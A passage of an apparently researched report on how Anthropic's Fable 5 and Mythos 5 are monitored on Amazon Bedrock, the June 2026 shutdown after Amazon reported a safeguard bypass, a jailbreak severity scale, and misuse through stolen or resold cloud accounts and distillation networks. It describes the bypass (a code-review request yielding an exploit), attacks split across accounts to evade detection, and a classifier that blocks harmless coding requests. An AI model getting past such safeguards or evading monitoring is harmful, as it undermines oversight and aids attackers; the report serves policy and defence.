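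When the systems found a suspicious pattern, they would create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The insurer's security team would retrieve it, look up the conversations in its own storage and decide what to do. Neither Amazon's nor Anthropic's staff would read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the insurer would pay Amazon for the storage.

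Anthropic aimed to make EFS broadly available during the autumn. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. By 25 November, EFS was in public beta for eligible organisations on Bedrock, Google Cloud, Claude Platform on AWS and Anthropic's own platform, but had yet to reach Microsoft Foundry. Customers can apply through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* form, but applying doesn't guarantee access.

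Anthropic also offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention for Fable while they waited. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026 and covers only internal use, according to AWS. The insurer could therefore use it to summarise claims files, but not to run a chatbot for policyholders. As of early November, AWS planned to store all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days once the exemption ended, so Amazon may store the prompts of any customer that hasn't set up its own storage by January.

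The temporary exemption weakens the argument for the rule. Anthropic considers retaining recent traffic necessary to catch the most sophisticated misuse, yet it has let some customers use Fable for months without retention. The risk may be small if these are large, well-known companies that use the model internally. But such companies also have credentials worth stealing, and credential theft is one of the main reasons Anthropic gives for keeping records.

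Once EFS is running, it should work well against outsiders who steal a customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief, knows what its staff normally do and can question them. Help Net Security points out that regulated companies objected more to who did the review than to the review itself, since their own employees already have clearance to read sensitive files. But these companies now need enough staff to deal with the alerts.

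EFS is much weaker when the customer itself causes the harm. If the insurer's managers had ordered the phishing campaign, the Safety Case would go to the company they run. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any duty to report back on an alert or any consequence for ignoring one. Checking eligibility before admitting a customer reduces this risk, but it can't show how the organisation will behave later. Anthropic or Amazon should at least be notified when a customer leaves a serious case unanswered, which wouldn't require them to read any prompts.

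### What Anthropic can still learn

On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic stores the text, and a small group of its approved reviewers can open flagged conversations. On Bedrock, Anthropic has no such access, even for the models it considers most dangerous. Its Service Specific Terms allow it to keep and review what customers send to Covered Models, but according to Amazon's documentation, Anthropic isn't receiving any of that content.

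Amazon could tell Anthropic a good deal without sharing prompts. For example, its terms on sharing usage information might allow it to disclose that it had suspended a customer. In April it also reserved the right to share anonymised classifier figures, but the November version of its abuse-detection page no longer mentions them. Neither company has publicly described what Anthropic now receives.

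Like OpenAI with Azure, Anthropic may not hear about a new jailbreak unless the cloud company describes it. Amazon could do this without exposing a customer's data by writing a similar prompt and sending Anthropic that instead of the customer's.

EFS leaves Anthropic with even less information on Bedrock. At the September launch, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer described an arrangement in which the bank keeps the data and Anthropic runs the detection. But on Bedrock, according to Pogorelec, Amazon runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. The Safety Cases go to the customer, so Anthropic may not know that a case exists unless Amazon or the customer shares more information.

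Storing each customer's records separately could also make some attacks harder to find. Anthropic justified the retention rule partly by the need to connect activity across accounts. A thief with keys stolen from five companies could split an attack across their accounts. Amazon runs the detection for all five and could in principle compare them, but the published descriptions of EFS don't make clear whether it does. No system confined to Bedrock could connect this activity to the thief's accounts on other platforms.

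Anthropic's Covered Models page describes one policy for every platform, which makes Anthropic seem to have more control over Bedrock than Amazon's documentation suggests. For example, Anthropic promises there that its enforcement systems apply to all traffic, even from customers with temporary zero retention. On Bedrock, those systems would presumably have to be software that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

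The two companies also describe the storage period differently. Anthropic requires the text to be kept for at least 30 days, or longer for safety investigations or legal reasons, while Amazon promises to keep it for up to 30 days. Both descriptions would be accurate if Amazon deleted everything on the thirtieth day. If Amazon deleted it sooner, it would keep its promise to customers but not meet Anthropic's policy.

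Their rules on zero retention are easier to reconcile. According to Anthropic's page, zero retention isn't available wherever customers can access Covered Models, except under the temporary exemption. This is consistent with Foundry, where a customer with zero retention needs a separate Azure subscription for these models. On Bedrock, a customer can use Fable while Amazon stores nothing from older Claude models in the same account.

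Anthropic still influences who gets an exemption. In October, AWS's *Data retention* said that Anthropic managed eligibility for zero retention on Claude. The November version refers customers to AWS instead, but still ties approval to eligibility for EFS. Amazon makes these decisions in coordination with the model provider. Anthropic can therefore help decide which Bedrock customers Amazon monitors less closely, without seeing how any of them use the model.

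## Amazon's security report and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Amazon had been selling Claude Fable 5 for two days when it told the US government about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The next day the government restricted the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from every customer on every platform. It remained unavailable for about two and a half weeks.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. AWS offered Fable that day through Claude Platform on AWS and through Bedrock, where it was first available in Virginia and Stockholm. Google Cloud listed it the same day, and Microsoft's GitHub added it to its Copilot coding assistant.

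Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test the safeguards before launch.

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report by its researchers. According to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that the researchers had used Fable to get information about cyberattacks. At least five other companies had also called officials by Friday morning, but Axios doesn't name them or describe what they reported.

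It is unclear whose idea the testing was. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused.

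Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a copy seen by Bloomberg (News Times, 2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

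Amazon runs the model on Bedrock, so Anthropic needed its help to withdraw access there. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), which republishes service notices, lists the notice at 1:26 a.m. on 13 June without giving a time zone. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* is dated 12 June, so the time is probably UTC, which would be 9:26 p.m. on 12 June in Washington. If so, AWS posted the notice about four hours after Anthropic received the order.

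### Why nobody could block only foreign nationals

The Dutch insurer would have been easy to exclude. Export rules treat a company incorporated outside the United States as foreign, and Amazon has the insurer's billing address.

An American customer would have been much harder to deal with. Suppose an insurer in Ohio has 300 claims handlers, a dozen of whom are foreign citizens working in the US on temporary visas. All 300 use an internal tool that sends requests to Bedrock with the company's credentials. Amazon can tell that a request came from the insurer's account, but it doesn't know which employee typed it or what citizenship that person holds. Even if Amazon shared the prompt with Anthropic under Fable's data-sharing rule, the text would rarely reveal the employee's nationality.

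Some requests pass through additional companies before they reach the model. Vercel, for example, sells a gateway that connects its customers' software to models from many providers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a foreign employee could also reach a restricted model through a sales platform or an autonomous agent. An agent that processes claims overnight may have no identifiable user whose nationality anyone could check.

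The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign billing addresses would have breached the order by leaving the Ohio insurer's foreign employees with access. Shutting down both models for everyone was the only safe way to comply that evening. Given time, the insurer could probably have identified and blocked its foreign employees, and Anthropic could have asked more of its own users for passports through Persona, the firm that already checks some of those users.

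### What Amazon's researchers found

The public description of Amazon's report comes mainly from Anthropic. Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Fable's safeguards were meant to block at least some of this.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the one attack demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much less capable model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

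Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and AI models need to answer such questions for defenders to keep up with attackers. Moussouris doesn't work for Anthropic, but Anthropic chose her to read the report, and the public has no comparable assessment from an expert chosen by the government.

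A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" in how it approached Fable's release, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site, relays a Politico report in which a senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

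That verification doesn't contradict Anthropic's tests. The agency could confirm that the technique got past Fable's safeguards even if the results were no more dangerous than what other models offered. But Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, which can find flaws that other models miss, so two or three simple results might have led to more serious ones. Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and ruling this out would have required testing the technique on more difficult code.

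A short pause for that testing would have been reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't justify withdrawing the model worldwide for more than two weeks. Anthropic had a strong argument against recalling a model over a narrow bypass. Every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some narrow way, so applying that standard to all companies would stop most new releases.

The government may have had another reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. The basis for that suspicion is unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

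### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never for anything this broad.

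The letter cited two legal powers. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these powers to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

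The main legal dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives an answer. Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable never sees the model's source code or its weights (the numbers that make it work). In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.

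The government could answer that remote access lets a rival extract the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the same regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

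Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a restricted item. This theory is more promising because the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any such items.

A broad reading of the letter would matter to every company that sells AI over a cloud to foreign customers. It is also unclear who the exporter would be on Bedrock, where Amazon runs the model and returns the answers. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and Amazon said in its public notice that it acted at Anthropic's request.

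Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later.

In July, members of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, how the department had reached its decision. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler acknowledged that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order, but said they weren't required to. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, for the technical assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic built the new safeguards after Lutnick sent the letter, so this later judgment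 doesn't show what CAISI thought of the original ones at the time.

### The return of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the shutdown. Talks ended on Monday 15 June with the controls still in place, according to the University of Georgia's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*.

On 26 June, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which he also reserved the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved, all based in the US.

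Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes some sense, because the government knew who would be using Mythos, whereas anyone could buy Fable. The new rule was also far easier to apply, because Anthropic and the cloud companies could match a list of organisations to accounts and no longer had to know the nationality of each person behind a request.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic brought Fable back on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on the three large clouds "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a developer got an answer from Fable on Bedrock at 3:50 p.m. Japanese time on 1 July, when it was still 11:50 p.m. on 30 June in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

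| Route | Withdrawal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | Evening of 12 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Evening of 12 June | In the US by 2:50 a.m. on 1 July, Washington time |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Vercel's AI Gateway | 12 June | 1 July |
| Google Cloud | No entry in its release notes | Soon after 1 July; exact date unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | Exact time unclear | Soon after 1 July; exact date unclear |

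The Copilot dates come from GitHub (2026) and its later post on X, and the gateway dates come from Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record Fable 5's launch on 9 June but not its withdrawal or return. A customer trying to document when its staff had access, as Greenberg Traurig advises, would need another source for those dates.

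Even on Bedrock, not every customer got Fable back at the same time. The Classmethod developer found the model listed as active in five regions, up from two in June, and could use it through an address that keeps requests in the United States. Requests with worldwide routing failed, and so did all requests to the newer bedrock-mantle endpoint. These are one developer's results, and one of the errors was related to data retention settings. Still, the Dutch insurer might have been unable to use Fable after reading that it was back.

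### The new classifier

Fable returned with a classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

That figure applies to one technique and doesn't show how well Fable would resist others. Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities according to Anthropic's tests, so blocking would barely hinder an attacker looking for those flaws. The classifier would be more useful if someone could have used the technique to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, but Anthropic doesn't believe that was possible.

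The extra protection inconveniences ordinary programmers. Fable's classifiers already blocked many probably harmless requests by design, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Vercel advised its customers to set up a second model to take over when Fable refused.

### Withdrawing a model from every seller

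The shutdown shows that a model provider can remove a model from the market within hours, even from a cloud company that runs the model on its own machines. The provider can do this without knowing who is using the model or why. Stopping one dangerous customer on Bedrock is much harder, because someone first has to notice the customer.

The withdrawal worked because customers never receive a copy of Claude. Once Amazon stopped serving Fable, every product built on Bedrock's version lost the model, even if its seller did nothing. Nobody could have withdrawn OpenAI's gpt-oss models this way, because users can download them and run their own copies.

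On Bedrock, the withdrawal still depended on Amazon's cooperation. Amazon's contract may require it to remove a model when Anthropic asks, but Amazon hasn't published such a term. In this case it had no obvious reason to refuse, because it had reported the security problem itself and the US government had just threatened penalties over access to the model. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic discovered a serious flaw on its own and a cloud company with thousands of paying customers thought the risk was exaggerated.

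Buying from a different seller or in a different region didn't protect customers either. AWS offered Fable in Stockholm, but the withdrawal covered every region. European politicians took this as a warning about depending on American AI companies. Nolan quotes several, including the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and argued that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

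Most companies could keep working by switching to Opus 4.8, which the order didn't affect. Those that had tested and approved only Fable for a task may have had to test and approve Opus 4.8 first. Security teams that relied on Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own organisations' systems lost more, since they had no equivalent Claude model to switch to. The order was meant to keep a powerful hacking tool away from adversaries, but it also kept these teams from using it for two weeks.

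### Amazon as seller, investor, competitor and tester

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and earns money when customers use Claude on Bedrock. It also develops its own Nova models and sells OpenAI's, which compete with Claude. It had used Mythos Preview as a partner in Project Glasswing. Amazon supplied evidence, but only the government could issue the order, so Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) goes too far when it also calls Amazon a "regulator".

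There is a good case for having resellers test the models they sell. Amazon employs many security researchers and understands how attackers use cloud services. It also suffers if a model helps someone break into its customers' systems, so it has its own reason to look for problems. Model providers choose most of the outside testers who examine their models before release, but Amazon didn't need Anthropic's permission to keep testing after the launch, and it could take its findings elsewhere if Anthropic dismissed them.

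Amazon's investment makes its warning more credible in one respect, because Jassy had little to gain financially from a crisis at a company in which Amazon owned a large stake. Bedrock also lost one of its newest products in the shutdown. The other companies that called officials may have had independent evidence, but without knowing what they said, it is impossible to tell whether they confirmed Amazon's findings or repeated them.

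But Amazon's competing interests make it hard to rely on as a neutral judge. It has its own models, so it can benefit when customers doubt a rival's. It also sells models from several providers, so it can recover some of the lost sales when its customers switch. There is no evidence that Amazon acted for either reason, but outsiders couldn't have told if it had, because it made its case in private calls and won't discuss them.

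The private route also made mistakes harder to correct. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the decision. If officials had shown the report to Anthropic and to a few independent experts before acting, they could have learned in a day or two whether weaker models produced the same results. Instead, Amodei had to argue this point by phone, in what *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes as a series of tense calls. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports, citing Politico, that officials were "unmoved" because they felt they already had proof.

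Amazon's conduct as a seller doesn't suggest an emergency. It controlled the machines that ran Fable on Bedrock and could have suspended the model there on Thursday night, when it called the government. There is no public sign that it did so before Anthropic's request on Friday. Perhaps Amazon thought the decision belonged to Anthropic or the government, or feared breaking its contracts with customers. Still, a reseller that considers a model dangerous enough to report to senior officials should be able to explain why it is still selling that model.

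On balance, resellers' tests are worth having, provided someone without a stake in the result can check them. A cloud company could send its findings to the model provider and CAISI at the same time, with enough detail for both to repeat the test. The government would still hear about a problem the provider wanted to play down, and the provider could respond to the evidence.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

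The dispute in June was partly about terminology. Officials and Amazon spoke of a jailbreak, while Anthropic distinguished between a narrow bypass and a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The industry had no agreed scale for ranking cases between the two. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable's return.

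The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores.

| Measure | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
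| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can go above it, for example if the model has found a critical flaw in very common software, but not below it.

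Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

According to Anthropic, other models could produce everything in Amazon's report. If so, the capability gain would be zero and the finding would be rated CJS-0. Officials would probably have disputed that score, but the two sides could have tested it by giving the same code to other models and comparing the results.

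As more models become able to find serious flaws, the scale assigns a lower score to a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in Claude, even though attackers as a whole have become more capable. That is reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing it would achieve little if attackers could use another. But the scale would be a poor way to judge whether the overall danger is growing.

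Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks for Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme for letting researchers warn other affected companies and publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay researchers and covers only cyber jailbreaks, but AI Frontiers notes most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes altogether.

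### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic committed to giving government partners early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before general release. It also promised technical staff to help them and computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic will work with the government and other companies on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

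Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and share any new safeguards for independent testing. What Anthropic can report about activity on Bedrock depends partly on what Amazon shares. Fable's retention rule originally allowed Amazon to pass customers' prompts to Anthropic, but Amazon has since taken over the review. The published commitments don't cover what Amazon must pass on, or whether a cloud company should tell Anthropic about a jailbreak before calling officials.

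These commitments build on an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Anthropic wants Congress or regulators to turn such arrangements into binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, with a clear process for blocking unsafe models. Its own commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic had strong reasons to make them. It was preparing to go public, and Bove points out that investors would worry if the government could switch off the company's best models at any time.

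Kessler was asked at the July hearing what would happen if the next developer refused to cooperate. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

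## Resold and stolen cloud accounts

When the US government let certain organisations return to Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic and the cloud companies had to match the organisations' names to accounts. This works only if the account holder is the one sending the prompts. Someone who can't buy Claude openly, or doesn't want to, can send prompts through an account that the cloud company believes belongs to somebody else.

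That person might open an account under a false name, using a stolen payment card or free credit for new customers. They might instead steal a real customer's credentials. If a thief copied the key that the Dutch insurer's software uses on Bedrock, the insurer would get the bill. Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity group, points out that a Bedrock request sent with stolen but valid credentials looks technically the same as a legitimate one.

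A user can also stay hidden by buying access from a proxy reseller, an unauthorised seller that passes customers' requests through accounts it controls. The reseller may have opened those accounts fraudulently, stolen them or bought them. The cloud company sees the accounts but not the customers using them. The reseller can read and keep everything its customers send.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, describes an account that turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour using Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A reviewer could have learned little about any one customer from the account's history, because it mixed all their work together.

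Resellers attract customers mainly with low prices and access from countries that the model providers don't serve. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises an investigation by the think tank ChinaTalk, reports that developers in China can buy Claude for as little as 10 percent of the usual price. Some sellers make up the difference by selling logs of their customers' prompts or secretly substituting a cheaper model. Researchers at the German institute CISPA tested a proxy service that claimed to offer Gemini 2.5 and found that it scored 37 percent on a set of medical questions, compared with about 84 percent for the model on Google's own API. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so its account of how the sellers get their supply is less certain than CISPA's test results.

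### Distillation through proxy networks

According to Anthropic, the largest known users of these networks are Chinese AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic bars these companies from using Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

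That is about 700 exchanges per account on average, which wouldn't look unusual for a business. Anthropic found the campaigns largely by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also used technical data attached to the requests, which in some cases identified particular researchers.

The proxy services behind the campaigns spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

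By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It called Alibaba's the largest it had measured. The table lists the five for which Anthropic published totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where Anthropic gave a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
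| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The figures cover periods that differ too much for a ranking, and some of the growth since February may come from better detection. But they show that banning accounts achieved little. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Some of those accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

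Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi model to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with China's army, loaded surveillance data about a single person into what they believed was Kimi. Sign-up questions could not have identified this user, who had never tried to sign up for Claude.

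Neither of Anthropic's reports shows how much of the distillers' traffic came through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The totals may leave out most of the traffic on Bedrock and Google Cloud, because Anthropic can't see prompts to its ordinary models there. The 151 million exchanges could therefore undercount Alibaba's use, or Alibaba may have had little need for the clouds.

US agencies agree that cloud platforms were one route for distillation campaigns. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes companies spreading their requests across model providers' own APIs, cloud providers and third-party services so that nobody could detect the whole campaign from one place. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. The agencies also concluded that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount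 of data from Claude Fable 5, despite a rule requiring companies to store Fable's traffic.

Some of the advisory's dates are odd. It lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns as a reason for stricter chip export controls. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called similar accusations by the White House "pure slander". Still, Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their platforms, and the agencies name several of the same firms, so the basic claim is fairly well supported, although outsiders can't check the totals.

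### Small resellers and free cloud credits

Other resellers are much smaller. In August 2026, Okta, which sells login and identity software, published a study of more than half a dozen services that advertised on underground forums and messaging platforms.

One reseller charged between 5 and 15 percent of the official price for Claude. According to its website, it pooled accounts with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new AWS customers to spend on Bedrock and other services. Okta saw the advertisements and confirmed that Amazon offered the credit. It also found a status page, left open by mistake, that showed 881 users.

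Okta inferred that the seller had probably opened Bedrock accounts fraudulently, but it doesn't describe tracing a prompt to one. It also says the prompts passed to Anthropic, which wouldn't happen on Bedrock, where Amazon runs the model. The seller's claim that the discount came from free credits isn't strong evidence either, because someone dealing in stolen accounts would have good reason to tell customers the same thing.

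The evidence about Google Cloud is weaker. Another reseller claimed to use credits meant for start-ups, and a sample answer on its website contained an identifier typical of Google's platform. When Okta tested the service, none of the answers contained that identifier. The reseller may have stopped using Google or copied the sample from elsewhere. Okta reported its findings to Amazon, Google and Anthropic but doesn't say how the companies responded.

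If the first seller was telling the truth, its profits were small. At those prices, $100 of Bedrock credit would bring in between $5 and $15, and the seller would have to pay for a phone number, an email address and perhaps a payment card out of that. Amazon offered another $100 to customers who completed certain activities, which would at most double the income. A sign-up check that added $20 to the cost of each account could make such a business unprofitable, but would make little difference to a company the size of Alibaba.

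### Stolen credentials since 2024

Security companies began reporting thefts of cloud access to AI models in 2024. That May, *LLMjacking*, by the cloud security firm Sysdig, described attackers who stole a company's cloud credentials and tried to use them to access Claude. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. The attackers also had a program that checked whether credentials worked on ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and Google's Vertex AI, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers looking to sell on private info*.

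Permiso, another security company, set a trap to learn what thieves wanted the models for. On 25 June 2024 it left an AWS key in a public file on GitHub, and strangers tried to use it on Bedrock within minutes. Amazon's automated systems detected the exposed key and emailed Permiso the same day. On 1 August the systems restricted the key, but the restriction didn't cover Bedrock. One attacker's requests then rose into the thousands, and Amazon blocked the activity about 35 hours later, 42 days after the first malicious use.

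Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports over 75,000 successful requests in two days. Almost all were sexual roleplay, apparently for a commercial chatbot service, and a small share involved the sexual exploitation of children. The thieves submitted Bedrock's use-case form with false details if the victim hadn't already submitted one, and otherwise reused the victim's. Permiso gave its logs to Amazon and Anthropic, which already knew about the jailbreaks but would not normally have had the prompts.

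Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network the company calls Storm-2139, whose members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Azure OpenAI. They changed what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which allowed it to seize a website the group relied on.

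The seizure prompted some members to blame one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. By February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. No judgment in the case seems to have become public since. Through the lawsuit, Microsoft identified people involved and took a website offline, but only after the group had stolen access from customers.

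The trade has continued. In February 2026, Sysdig reported that an intruder had found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage, moved through 19 identities in the victim's systems and used Bedrock at the victim's expense. Red Sky Alliance cites an investigation that recorded more than 35,000 attack sessions and found a marketplace reselling access to over 30 model providers. The session count includes attempts, so it doesn't show how many thefts succeeded.

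Thieves have also begun to use stolen access for further break-ins. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys from their targets' software suppliers, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A company that protects its own systems well can still lose a key through a supplier. The Dutch insurer's key, for instance, might also be stored at the firm that maintains its claims software.

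### An attack split over four platforms

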